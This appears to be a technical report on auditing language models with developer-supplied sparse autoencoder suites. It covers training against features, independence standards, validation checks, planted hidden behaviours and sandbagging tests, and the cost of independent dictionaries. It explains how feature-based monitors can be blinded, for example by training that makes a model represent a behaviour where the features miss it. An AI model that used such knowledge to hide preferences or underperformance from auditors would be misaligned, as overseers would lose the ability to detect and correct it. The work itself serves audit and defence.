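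The team then added a penalty on these features to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers:

$$L_{\text{training}} = L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{reduce}}$$

$$L_{\text{reduce}} = \mathbb{E}_{j \neq u}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_j} \left[ \sum_{s \in S_u} \text{ReLU}\big( f_s(x) - \alpha_j \big) \right]$$

The first term, $L_{\text{cross-entropy}}$, is the usual penalty for predicting the example answers badly, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. The set $S_u$ contains the features for the unwanted language $u$, and $D_j$ contains activations from text in another language $j$. The raw score of feature $s$, before any threshold, is $f_s(x)$, and $\alpha_j$ is the average of that score on language $j$. The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature adds to the loss only when it scores above its average.

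Suppose a Chinese-language feature has an average raw score of 0.2 on English text. If it scores 1.7 on an English token, it adds 1.5 to the sum. If it scores 0.1, it adds nothing.

With a dataset of 210,000 examples, ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3-1.7B left unwanted Chinese in 0.81 per cent of answers, and the added loss reduced this to 0.22 per cent. The improvement was smaller in Qwen3-8B, from 0.96 to 0.66 per cent. The team also tried two methods that did not use SAE features, and the added loss beat both in each model.

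The purpose is benign, and the team had direct evidence that the behaviour had improved because it counted the switches in the models' answers. But the features are no longer an independent measure of the behaviour. The model can lower the penalty by switching into Chinese less often, or by representing the switch in a way that these features don't detect. Either could explain why an auditor later finds low activation in them. In Qwen3-8B, about two thirds of the unwanted switches remained after the training, so low activation would be poor evidence that the model had stopped switching.

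The same would apply to a feature for praising the maker's products. Suppose a search for this feature normally finds 90 per cent of the assistants that favour those products, but only 20 per cent after training has suppressed the feature. If 5 per cent of assistants have this bias, the probability that an assistant is biased despite a clean result would rise from 0.5 per cent to 4.0 per cent. A new dictionary might not solve the problem, because it could learn nearly the same direction, and training has already changed how the model uses that direction.

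The Qwen team also used features to train models not to repeat themselves endlessly. It found features that grow stronger as the repetition continues. During reinforcement learning, it amplified these features in one answer of each group, so that the model would produce a repetitive answer and learn to avoid it. It did not penalise the features themselves, because they are also active when a model repeats something for a good reason, such as restating the user's question. The training acts on the answers, so its effect on the features is less direct and harder to predict.

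For safety training, the team identified features related to harmful requests, had a language model write new prompts from the features' descriptions, and kept only the prompts that activated the intended feature. Replacing half of a set of 8,000 ordinary safety examples with examples made this way raised the model's accuracy at refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones from 71.75 to 77.75 per cent. The new examples activated 99.74 per cent of the target features, but this figure is partly circular because the team had selected the examples for activating those features. The accuracy test is better evidence because it did not depend on the features. An auditor who used the same features to check whether the model recognises harmful requests would face the same circularity.

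These experiments don't show that Alibaba trained its released models this way. But the Qwen team presents the suite as a set of tools for developing models, so an auditor of a later Qwen model should ask whether its training used the suite's features. A useful answer would list the features by layer, number and dictionary version, and state whether the developer used them in a loss, to choose data or to steer answers during training. Companies that customise an open-weight model can also train on the features of a public suite, so the auditor of a customised assistant has to ask both the original developer and the company that customised it.

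### How financial auditors treat a company's own information

Financial auditors also depend on records and experts from the company they are auditing, but under detailed rules. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets these rules for audits of listed companies. Under its standard *AS 1105*, evidence from a knowledgeable, independent source is generally more reliable than evidence from the company alone, and evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. Auditors who use information the company produced must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over it, and must judge whether it is precise and detailed enough for the purpose.

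Further rules apply to specialists, such as an actuary who values the company's pension obligations. The auditor must assess the specialist's knowledge, skill and ability, and whether the company can significantly affect the specialist's judgments, for instance as an employer. The auditor also evaluates the specialist's data, assumptions and methods. The auditor needs more persuasive evidence about the specialist's work the more the company can influence the specialist and the more the audit's conclusion depends on that work.

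The international equivalent is ISA 500. The version issued by the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), *ISA (UK and Ireland) 500* (2013), requires auditors to evaluate the "competence, capabilities and objectivity" of an expert whose work the company used. In guidance to a later edition, the FRC lists self-interest and reviewing one's own work among the threats to objectivity. It adds that auditors can't ordinarily regard an expert on the company's staff as more objective than its other employees.

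The PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) explains that different standards apply to a company's specialist, a specialist on the auditor's staff and an outside specialist the auditor hires. By analogy, the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope 2 would be a company's specialist in an audit of Gemma. Someone the auditor hired to train a separate SAE would be the auditor's specialist. The team's publications make its competence easy to establish, but the auditor would need to scrutinize its objectivity as closely as that of any other Google employee.

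The comparison is most useful on completeness. The FRC points out that if a financial auditor suspects a company has left debts out of its accounts, testing the recorded debts would not be relevant. It suggests looking at unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and later payments. A dictionary is like the list of recorded debts, because checking every feature in it would not reveal one that is missing. The brand-swapping test is more like a supplier's statement, because its result doesn't depend on which features the developer included in the dictionary.

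Under PCAOB rules, auditors who pick out suspicious items for testing can't project the results to the items they didn't pick. Similarly, if the 50 most suspicious features turn out to be harmless, the auditor still doesn't know whether the rest of the dictionary is. The PCAOB also warns that collecting more evidence of the same type can't make up for its poor quality. This warning applies to an auditor who searches many dictionaries from one developer.

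The comparison fails in several ways:

- **There is no total to check against.** A financial auditor can compare a list of invoices with the ledger, or a cash balance with the bank's records. Nobody has a complete list of what a language model represents, so the auditor can't measure how much of it a dictionary covers.
- **The field has no settled professional standards.** An actuary can have a licence and follow recognised methods. SAE researchers have no licensing body and no agreed measure of a good SAE.
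- **The auditor may have no leverage.** A financial auditor can ask for documents and interviews, and can count a refusal as evidence. Someone who has merely downloaded an open-weight model can ask which features the developer trained on, but the developer has no obligation to reply. The auditor can at least report that it didn't.
- **A suite is also an instrument.** A company's records are part of what the auditor examines, while the auditor uses an SAE to do the examining. It is as if the company had supplied the scales for weighing its own stock.

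An AI auditor can run the actual model as often as necessary and intervene in it, which is an advantage over a financial auditor, who can't rerun a company's year with one transaction removed.

The rules do not apply to SAE suites because they concern financial statements, and the PCAOB's appendix on company specialists also excludes people whose special skill is in information technology. The IAASB, the international board that writes ISA 500, has published non-authoritative guides on managing the quality of AI tools that auditors use, but they add no requirements.

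Having rules doesn't ensure that auditors follow them, either. The PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) lists testing the accuracy and completeness of company-produced information as a common area of deficiency in its 2021 and 2022 findings.

In August, the IAASB (2026) proposed revising ISA 500 to strengthen the requirements for evaluating whether information is relevant and reliable. Comments are due by 15 December. The board chose general principles over rules for particular technologies, so the revised standard is unlikely to settle how auditors should treat a developer's SAEs.

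### AI laws and audit frameworks

Recent AI rules deal more with who should audit than with whose tools auditors should use. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), some people interpret parts of the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice as implying a need for independent auditors. That reading would not prevent an auditor from relying on the developer's dictionary.

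*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) discusses two other examples. A 2026 UK toolkit for managing AI risks in the public sector recommends testing by people "independent from the AI project team" but does not specify how independent they must be. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard for organisations that certify how companies manage AI, requires those organisations to be impartial. None of these provisions specifically addresses an interpretability tool that the audited developer supplies.

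Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At the first level, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. At the second, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves and can detect cherry-picked results, but they still assume the company is not actively deceiving them. The third and fourth levels address deliberate deception, and Brundage and colleagues consider neither feasible yet.

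The framework doesn't set a level for SAE suites, but an auditor who accepts a clean result from an untested suite is trusting the developer's work without checking it, as at the first level. The fourth level calls for checks by several teams "with no shared dependencies", and teams that all used the developer's dictionary would not meet that condition. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of only validating the ones a company has selected.

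*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) argues that the output of interpretability tools needs validation no matter who made the tool, even when the output is readable.

Ghanem and Al-Bander's own proposal is the most directly relevant, although they designed it for audits of AI agents. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three questions: who controls the auditor, what technical components the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. They borrow a model from reliability engineering, in which two reviewers who share components tend to miss the same faults. If reviewers $A$ and $B$ miss a fault with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, then

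$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_A\,p_B + \rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

The formula can also be applied to two dictionaries that each have, for example, a 30 per cent chance of lacking a feature for favouritism. If their gaps are unrelated, there is a 9 per cent chance that both lack it. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 19.5 per cent, and with perfect correlation it is 30 per cent, so the second dictionary adds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that at a correlation of 0.5, no number of reviewers is worth more than two independent ones. The correlation between dictionaries from one developer could be higher or lower than 0.5, but a shared seed or training text would tend to raise it.

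A dictionary from the developer would probably count as a shared tool, which limits the grade for shared components to 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the same limit when a party won't disclose where its components came from, on the principle that "unknown is not independent". The overall grade would then be at most 1, even if a regulator had appointed and paid the auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander's provisional minimum for high-risk systems is 2.

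This seems too harsh for a finding that the auditor has confirmed on the model itself, since the conclusion no longer depends on the dictionary. It is more reasonable for a clean reading, which still depends on it. For such cases, Ghanem and Al-Bander also have a useful rule that every important record should state what it covers, what it leaves out and why. A record can be authentic and still cover only part of its subject. An auditor could ask the developer for such a statement about a suite, including any features the developer removed or used in training. Without one, the auditor should limit the conclusion to the features and layers examined.

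## Checking a released suite without retraining it

An auditor who has only the published files can still test a suite before relying on it. The table lists six checks, ordered from the fewest resources required to the most.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Warning sign | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the files | Model files, SAE files and settings | Hashes and a trial L0 | A different hash, or an L0 far from the stated one | Changes the developer made before publication |
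| Re-measure quality | The auditor's own text | L0, unexplained variance and added loss for each kind of text | Much worse figures on text about the behaviour at issue | A missing direction that is rarely active |
| Reword the prompts | Several versions of each request | The overlap between the lists of top features | The features change but the answer doesn't | A feature that is missing from every list |
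| Relabel a sample | Features and the texts that activate them | New labels and scores | Published labels that fail on new texts | Features the dictionary lacks |
| Amplify and suppress | Suspicious features | Changes in the assistant's answers | No effect, or an equal effect on unrelated answers | The same preference in other features or in the residue |
| Plant behaviours | Copies of the model with a known hidden behaviour | Rates of detection and false alarm | Low detection, especially of behaviours that favour the developer | Failures that affect only natural behaviours |

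### Matching the files to the model

The auditor first checks whether the assistant's exact name, revision and type (base or chat) match those in the suite's settings files. The auditor also compares cryptographic hashes (short codes that change if any byte of a file changes) to check whether their copy is the one the developer published.

The auditor also has to take activations from the right place in the model. McDougall and colleagues number layers from zero, so their layer 20 is the twenty-first. Their residual-stream SAEs take the activation after the layer's MLP has added its output. They rescaled the finished SAEs so that users can feed in raw activations, but other developers' SAEs may require preprocessed activations. Delisle and Tan (2026) note in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 centre and normalise each token's activation before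 encoding it.

Running a few pages of ordinary text through the SAE will expose most setup mistakes. If the average number of active features is far from the L0 in the settings file, the auditor probably has the wrong layer, scaling or model version. A normal result is less informative, because an SAE can score well even on a badly pruned model. The auditor should therefore use file hashes to rule out small differences. Matching hashes still don't prove that the developer's online service runs the published weights.

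### Re-measuring the quality figures

Next, the auditor computes L0, unexplained variance and added loss separately on ordinary web text, general conversations with the assistant, and conversations about buying phones. About 2 million tokens of each would match the amount Google DeepMind used. It found that running the model and the SAE with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers made a negligible difference, so the auditor can halve the memory needed.

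Results on the web text should roughly match the published figures, although an exact match is unlikely when the developer's evaluation text is private. Comparing results on phone conversations with results on general conversations is more useful. If the SAE does much worse on the phone conversations, a finding that they contain no problems deserves less trust.

An auditor should compare reconstruction error on texts of about equal length. Google DeepMind found that the error starts close to zero and rises rapidly over the first few tokens, so short prompts make an SAE look better than long ones do. Google DeepMind also excluded start-of-text and end-of-text tokens from its figures. For a chat model, an auditor should measure the error separately on the tokens that mark conversation turns, because Goodfire suspects that many features that influence a chat model are active on those tokens.

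Unexplained variance can also be misleadingly low for a reason that Delisle and Tan traced to massive activations. In many models, a few tokens, often the first in a text, have some activation entries far larger than all the others. Most of the variance then lies along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct that direction almost perfectly and score well while reconstructing everything else badly. If the dominant direction accounts for a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE makes almost no error along it, then

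$$\text{unexplained variance elsewhere} \approx \frac{\text{total unexplained variance}}{1-w}$$

If the dominant direction holds 90 per cent of the variance ($w$ = 0.9), an SAE that leaves 2 per cent of the total variance unexplained fails to explain 20 per cent of the variance in all other directions. Delisle and Tan's own SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B left 0.04 per cent of the total variance unexplained, but 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction.

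Delisle and Tan also tested the released suites. For the first Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, unexplained variance outside the dominant direction was only 2 to 5 per cent higher than the total. For Gemma Scope 2 it was typically 2.1 times the total, and for Qwen-Scope about 99 times. Alibaba had left extreme activations out of Qwen-Scope's training data without stating the cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried several cutoffs. The table shows the total unexplained variance for Qwen-Scope SAEs with an L0 of 50 at three layers.

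| Layer | All tokens | Without activations over 10 times the median size | Without activations over 20 times the median size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 102.1% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 18 | 22.5% | 32.9% | 32.9% |
| 30 | 7.4% | 28.3% | 7.4% |

A figure above 100 per cent means the SAE did worse than always guessing the average activation. At layer 7, leaving out 0.8 per cent of the tokens brought the figure down from above 100 per cent to an ordinary level. At layer 30, the same step made the SAE look almost four times worse, because reconstructing a few huge activations had improved its score. The higher cutoff removed nothing at layer 30. An auditor of a Qwen model should therefore report the figures with and without extreme activations, and ask Alibaba which cutoff it used.

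The share of variance an SAE leaves unexplained also depends on the length of the text. Delisle and Tan tested a released SAE for Pythia-160M, a small research model, and found 2.4 per cent of the variance unexplained in passages of 128 tokens but 11.9 per cent in passages of about 2,000. With the dominant direction excluded, the figures were 19.4 and 17.8 per cent, so this measure is better for comparing texts of different lengths.

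### Rewording the prompts

An auditor needs each reading to be dependable, not just the average. The auditor can test this by asking the model for the same phone advice in different words and checking whether the same features activate.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how far rewording can change the 20 most active features. They chose a word with many meanings in each of a set of Wikipedia sentences and reworded the text before it, either by replacing one word with a synonym or by having a language model rephrase the sentence. They calculated overlap as the number of features in the top 20 both before and after rewording, divided by the number in the top 20 at least once. The table gives the average overlap across layers, with the worst layer in brackets.

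| Model | One word replaced | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 (0.62) | 0.54 (0.33) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 (0.55) | 0.44 (0.30) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 (0.54) | 0.42 (0.33) |

An overlap of 0.54 means that about 14 of the 20 features stay on the list, and 0.42 means that about 12 do. The Gemma SAEs come from Google, and the Llama SAEs come from EleutherAI, not from Meta or the makers of Llama Scope.

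These numbers are worse than an auditor would see by rewording prompts. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for all the rewordings of a sentence, drew a box around them, and searched the box for the point that changed the top features most. That point need not correspond to any real sentence. In their main example, which asks how someone could "culture" a sample with laboratory equipment, the search removed all four biology-related features from the top eight. This doesn't show that changing "someone" to "somebody" would remove them.

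Ladner and Althoff also point out that the model itself may respond differently to the new wording, in which case its features ought to change. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction in 21 per cent of the single-word replacements. The auditor can partly separate the two explanations by using real rewordings and comparing the assistant's answers as well as its features. If the assistant recommends the same phone for the same reasons every time but the feature for the maker's products appears with only some wordings, the auditor should distrust readings based on one wording. It's safer to run each request in perhaps ten versions and report how often a feature appears.

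### Proving a limit on the error

Ladner and Althoff's second contribution is a method for proving how large an SAE's error can get. They again start from a box, which gives a lowest and a highest value for each entry of the activation, and look for a number $\delta$ such that

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the box}$$

In words, no entry of the reconstruction is ever wrong by more than $\delta$, whichever activation in the box the SAE receives.

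For example, suppose the encoder of the toy SAE from the first section uses the same directions as its decoder, with biases that produce the raw scores in the table. If each entry of the activation (1.3, 2.2, 0.7) can vary by up to 0.1, a feature's raw score can change by at most 0.1 times the sum of its absolute weights, which is 0.14 for each of the four features. The score for the maker's products stays between 1.86 and 2.14, and the score for cooking can't exceed 0.44. No score crosses the threshold of 0.5, so the same two features are active throughout this range, which makes the worst error easy to calculate. It is 0.212, compared with 0.1 for the original activation.

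If the entries can vary by 0.2, the cooking score can reach 0.58. The feature might then jump from zero to more than 0.5, and the proof has to cover both cases, which makes the bound looser. Ladner and Althoff found looser bounds for Gemma Scope than for a GPT-2 dictionary and attributed the difference to these jumps.

For real SAEs, the true worst-case error lies between the largest error found by an attack and the smallest $\delta$ that can be proved. At layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the median attack error was 0.055 and the median proven bound was 0.225 for single-word replacements. For rephrased sentences, the medians were 0.187 and 1.935. In all the models, the errors grew in later layers.

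The largest model tested so far is Gemma 2 2B, with 2.6 billion weights, and the largest dictionary tested, for Llama 3.2 1B, has 131,072 features. The median time on a laptop was about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer, so 200 sentences at one layer would take nearly five hours. The method can't yet prove anything about a whole model at once, and nobody has shown that it works on a model the size of Llama 3.3 70B.

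A small $\delta$ would assure an auditor that the SAE doesn't fail badly on any wording of a request, but it wouldn't show whether the labels are accurate. The permitted error could also hide a weak preference, and Ladner and Althoff warn that an SAE that closely matches the model may still never represent an unsafe feature.

### Relabelling a sample

To check the labels, the auditor picks features at random, collects new texts that activate them, and has a language model from another company write new labels. A model then predicts which further texts activate each feature, using first the published label and then the new one. Those texts should include near misses, which resemble the activating texts but don't activate the feature. A published label is bad if it predicts poorly and the new one predicts well. A few bad labels are normal, but a cluster of them around subjects awkward for the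 developer would be suspicious.

One round of scoring isn't enough. van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check in which researchers repeat the scoring with different random samples of text. They treat the scores as unreliable if the reliability measure is below 0.5, and distrust a list of the best features if it overlaps with the list from another sample by less than twice the amount expected by chance. The scoring method closest to Google's fails the first test for both of the models they studied. Averaging helps. By a standard formula, the mean of $k$ independent rounds has a reliability of

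$$\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

where $r$ is the reliability of one round. Reaching 0.5 would take 5 rounds for Pythia-160M ($r$ = 0.18) and 14 for Apertus-8B ($r$ = 0.07). Checking whether the labels from different rounds are worded alike is not a substitute, because van der Ben and colleagues found that the wording stayed similar even when the scores varied widely.

They also ask researchers to report the text collection, how they chose the activating examples, the number of rounds, the labelling model and at least one measure of stability. An auditor should also report how many features activated too rarely to test. Van der Ben and colleagues required ten activating texts per feature, which excluded 51 per cent of the features in Apertus-8B. Those features remain untested, and a feature for favouritism could easily be among them.

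The number of features to inspect depends on how common bad ones are. If a share $p$ of the features is bad, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen features are all good is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad feature, this must be no more than 0.05, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Bad features in the dictionary | Features to inspect |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
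| 1 feature in 65,536 | 62,260 |

The last row uses a simpler calculation. When only one feature is bad, the chance of sampling it equals the share of the dictionary that the auditor inspects, so a 95 per cent chance requires inspecting 62,260 of the 65,536 features. With ten bad features, the auditor would still have to inspect about 17,000.

These numbers hold only if the auditor recognises every bad feature in the sample. If the check catches only half of them, the auditor must sample 598 features instead of 299 to find one when 1 per cent are bad.

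A random sample of 299 features with no bad ones is good evidence that the labels are mostly sound. But it is consistent with as many as 655 bad features in a dictionary of 65,536, and an auditor looking for favouritism may care about only one of them. Checking every feature that matters is more efficient. If requests for phone advice activate 400 different features, the auditor can relabel all 400 with little more work than the random sample takes.

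### Looking for an omitted feature

An auditor could inspect all 65,536 features and still not find out which ones the dictionary lacks, so checking for omissions requires a separate test. One test that requires few resources compares what the model represents with what the SAE reconstructs.

The auditor runs many pairs of requests that differ only in whether a phone carries the maker's name or a rival's. Let $a$ be the average difference between the model's activations in each pair, and $\hat{a}$ the average difference between the SAE's reconstructions. The share of the difference that the SAE retains is

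$$\frac{a \cdot \hat{a}}{a \cdot a}$$

A value near 1 means that the dictionary can express the difference, although it may do so through several features with unhelpful labels. A value of 0.2 means that most of the difference is in the part of the activations that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct, so no features describe it.

Much of this difference will come from the names themselves. To reduce this effect, the auditor can run the same pairs in sentences that don't ask for advice, such as a note about a parcel's contents, and subtract the difference found there. The auditor can then repeat the procedure with two rival brands. If the SAE retains 90 per cent of the difference between the rivals but only 30 per cent when one brand is the developer's, it is losing information that the developer might want hidden. The loss could still be accidental, and the test only works for preferences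 that the auditor has thought of and can elicit with a pair of prompts.

### Amplifying and suppressing features

The intervention tests that auditors use to confirm a finding about the assistant also test the suite. If a feature's label implies an effect on recommendations, but neither amplifying nor suppressing the feature changes the recommendations, the label may describe only the text that activates the feature.

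Massive activations can cause false results here as well. Suppose an SAE reconstructs a large activation, (6, 0), using two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at strength 5. Their contributions are (3, 4) and (3, −4), so the second entries cancel. If the auditor suppresses the first feature, the activation becomes (3, −4). The second entry, previously zero, is now large and negative, and the model's answers may change for reasons unrelated to the feature's label.

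Delisle and Tan found this pattern in SAEs they trained themselves. They ranked features by how much suppressing each one worsened the model's predictions. In five of their ten models, an average of at least 43 of the 50 highest-ranked features had no counterpart in an SAE trained with another seed. Gemma 2 2B and 9B did not have this problem. To correct the ranking for an existing SAE, the auditor computes the dominant direction and excludes any feature whose squared cosine similarity with it is 0.01 or more. This removed 0.7 to 3.9 per cent of the active features in their SAEs.

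They also show how to add a control to an intervention. They edited features to make a model switch between "is" and "are" after the subject of a sentence changed from singular to plural. An edit counted as a success only if the model did not also switch when a different noun changed. In Pythia-1.4B, no edits succeeded when they chose features from the original ranking, but 32 per cent succeeded after they excluded the misleading features. In Gemma 2 2B, 64 to 65 per cent succeeded either way.

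In the phone audit, suppressing a feature should reduce the assistant's preference for its maker's phone without changing its choice between two rival phones. If both change by the same amount, the feature probably affects recommendations in general.

### Planting a known behaviour

The most informative and most resource-intensive check is to train a hidden behaviour into a copy of the model and see whether the suite reveals it. This gives the auditor an estimate of the chance of detection, which is needed to interpret the result when the suite reveals nothing in an audit.

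For Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 14B, an auditor can use the AuditBench models, which Sheshadri and colleagues built from these two and have already released along with the training data. For any other model, an auditor can copy their method. For each behaviour they planted through conversations, they trained a small add-on to the model with one pass over 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour.

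The person or program reading the features should not know which copies have been altered or how. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, researchers examined two models trained to underperform and found features for programming errors, hedging and refusal. The refusal feature was among the top 20 on capability tests but not on ordinary requests. That looks like good evidence of sandbagging, but the researchers already knew the models had been trained to underperform, and they warn that the same method might have led to false accusations of honest models.

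The auditor therefore needs unaltered copies and copies with unrelated behaviours to measure false alarms. Szablewski and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped curve to the scores of models with an unrelated behaviour and used its 95th percentile as their threshold. They had only seven scores for each threshold, and some thresholds were higher than all seven while others were lower than several. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, about one clean model in 20 will raise a false alarm, so the single detection among their 12 altered models on general prompts could easily be chance. Even if the detection was real and the test catches 1 in 12 altered models, a result with no alarm would lower a 5 per cent suspicion of favouritism only to 4.6 per cent.

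How an auditor plants the behaviour also affects the result. Szablewski and colleagues made several versions of each model that showed the behaviour about equally often. They compared each version with the original model using the logit lens, a method that converts activations into predictions of words. For the submarine behaviour in OLMo2-1B, submarine-related words received 69 per cent of the probability at the last layer when the researchers trained a finished model only on examples of the behaviour. Those words received 3 per cent when the researchers mixed similar examples into one of the model's normal training stages, with the examples making up less than 2 per cent of the data. A developer's real preference would more plausibly arise in the second way, so an auditor who uses only the first method will probably overestimate what the suite can detect.

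To test for deliberate omission, the auditor can plant favouritism towards the developer in some copies of the model and equal favouritism towards a rival in others. A suite with no deliberate omissions should reveal both about equally often, unless one brand is much rarer in its training text. If the suite reveals the favouritism in nine of ten copies that favour the rival but only two of ten that favour the developer, the auditor has a strong reason to ask for an explanation.

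The sampling formula also gives the number of copies needed. To be 95 per cent confident that the suite detects at least 90 per cent of such behaviours, the auditor needs 29 detections in 29 attempts. With ten detections in ten attempts, the auditor can be equally confident only that the rate is at least 74 per cent. These figures hold only if the attempts are independent, so 29 copies trained on nearly the same data would count as fewer than 29 attempts.

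### What a suite that passes has shown

If a suite passes every check, it fits the model under audit and reconstructs the relevant conversations about as well as other text. Its labels are mostly accurate, its features have measurable effects, and auditors using it find planted behaviours at a known rate. An auditor can then use the suite to find suspicious features, regardless of who made it.

Testing the suite on planted behaviours also makes a clean reading some evidence that a behaviour is absent. Suppose the suite detected 20 of 20 planted behaviours, which supports a detection rate of at least 86 per cent. At 86 per cent, a clean reading would reduce an auditor's initial 5 per cent probability of favouritism to about 0.7 per cent. This holds only if the suite detects the real preference as reliably as the planted ones. If it detects the real preference half as often, the probability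 falls only to about 2.9 per cent.

These checks can't show that the dictionary is complete. A developer could remove one feature without noticeably changing the quality figures or the result of a random relabelling. The tests for omission might reveal that the feature is missing, but only if the auditor thought to test for the preference it represents.

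## What it costs to train an independent dictionary

An auditor who suspects that a released dictionary lacks a feature can train another dictionary and look for the feature there. Training a complete suite takes the resources of a large company, but training one dictionary for one layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes less than a day on a single rented chip and costs about $60.

### Replacing a whole suite

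Google DeepMind used more than 20 per cent as much compute to make the first Gemma Scope as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. In its announcement, Google DeepMind says this compute was about 15 per cent of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B. It also saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22,500 terabytes) of activations to disk.

The two comparisons give similar estimates, about 6.3 × 10²² and 6.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations. The first is a fifth of the roughly 3.1 × 10²³ used to train GPT-3, and the second is 15 per cent of the roughly 4.4 × 10²³ used to train Gemma 2 9B.

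This averages about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations for each of the suite's 2,000 or so SAEs. The suite took so much compute mainly because it contains so many SAEs. It needed so much storage for the same reason. The activations for one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 tebibytes, and Google saved them for three sites in every layer of two models.

McDougall and colleagues give no total for compute or storage in their technical paper on Gemma Scope 2. The totals in circulation, about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters, come from a Google DeepMind statement quoted in Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*. The 110 petabytes would be about five times as much data as for the first suite. The parameter count is easy to believe, because the standard SAEs alone for the 27-billion-weight base model have about a trillion parameters.

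### The cost of one dictionary

To train one dictionary, the auditor runs the model on some text to collect activations and then trains the SAE on them. For a model with $N$ weights, activations of width $d$, a dictionary of $M$ features and $T$ tokens of text, the number of operations is about

$$C = 2NT + 12\,d\,M\,T$$

Running the model takes one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, or $2NT$ operations in total. The SAE has about $2dM$ weights, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. Training it takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to compute the output and four to work out how to change the weight, or about $12dMT$ in total.

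A timing that Google DeepMind published supports the second term. Its team took 45 milliseconds to process 4,096 activations for an SAE with 131,000 features on eight TPUv3 chips, and calculated that this used 50.8 per cent of the chips' peak speed. The formula gives about 52 per cent for Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584 numbers.

Suppose the assistant under audit has 27 billion weights, 64 layers and activations of width 5,120, and the auditor trains a dictionary of 81,920 features on 500 million tokens. Then

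$$2NT = 2.7 \times 10^{19}, \qquad 12\,d\,M\,T = 2.5 \times 10^{18}$$

The total is about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, close to the average for the first Gemma Scope. An Nvidia H100, a common chip for this work, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak. At 40 per cent of that rate, the job takes about 20 hours. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of an H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November.

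| What the auditor trains | Operations | Hours on one H100 | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictionary at one layer | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 20 | 60 |
| Another dictionary on the same saved activations | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 | 5 |
| One dictionary, with 8 billion tokens | 4.7 × 10²⁰ | 328 | 970 |
| All 64 layers, running the model once | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 131 | 385 |
| All 64 layers, with a separate run for each that stops at that layer | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 721 | 2,130 |

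Running the model accounts for more than 90 per cent of the cost of the first dictionary. The auditor can reduce this cost by stopping the model at the layer of interest, which for a middle layer cuts the job to about 11 hours. Once the activations are saved to disk, further dictionaries with other seeds or L0 values cost about 5 dollars each.

Because 500 million tokens may be too few for rare features, the third row uses as much text as Google used for most SAEs in the first Gemma Scope. That run still costs less than 1,000 dollars.

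These estimates assume that everything works the first time and that the model fits on the chip. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 54 GB, and the SAE needs about 13 GB more for its weights and the data structures used to train it, so an 80 GB H100 has just enough room. The formula also leaves out the part of the attention computation that grows with text length, but that part is small for short passages.

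When $M$ exceeds $N/6d$, which is about 880,000 features here, training the SAE takes more compute than running the model. Memory becomes a problem at smaller sizes. Goodfire measured 44.6 GiB for training a dictionary of 524,288 features with low-precision arithmetic. Recomputing some values instead of storing them reduced this to 22.9 GiB but made each step 1.39 times as long. Goodfire found that the memory savings barely affected results on a standard benchmark, but a separate test showed higher reconstruction error on rare tokens with large activations. An auditor looking for a rare preference should therefore be wary of such shortcuts.

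### Storing the activations or computing them again

Each activation in the example takes up 10,240 bytes at 16-bit precision, so 500 million of them fill about 5 TB per layer, or 328 TB for all 64 layers. To train another dictionary in 1.7 hours, the chip has to read activations at about 0.8 GB a second, which is faster than an ordinary hard drive can supply them.

Zhengfu He and colleagues avoided the storage problem when they made Llama Scope. They let the model fill a buffer with activations, trained the SAE on half of them in random order, and then refilled the buffer. They say a single Nvidia A100 is enough to train an SAE for an 8-billion-parameter model this way. The drawback is that the model must regenerate the same activations for every new dictionary trained at the same point in the model.

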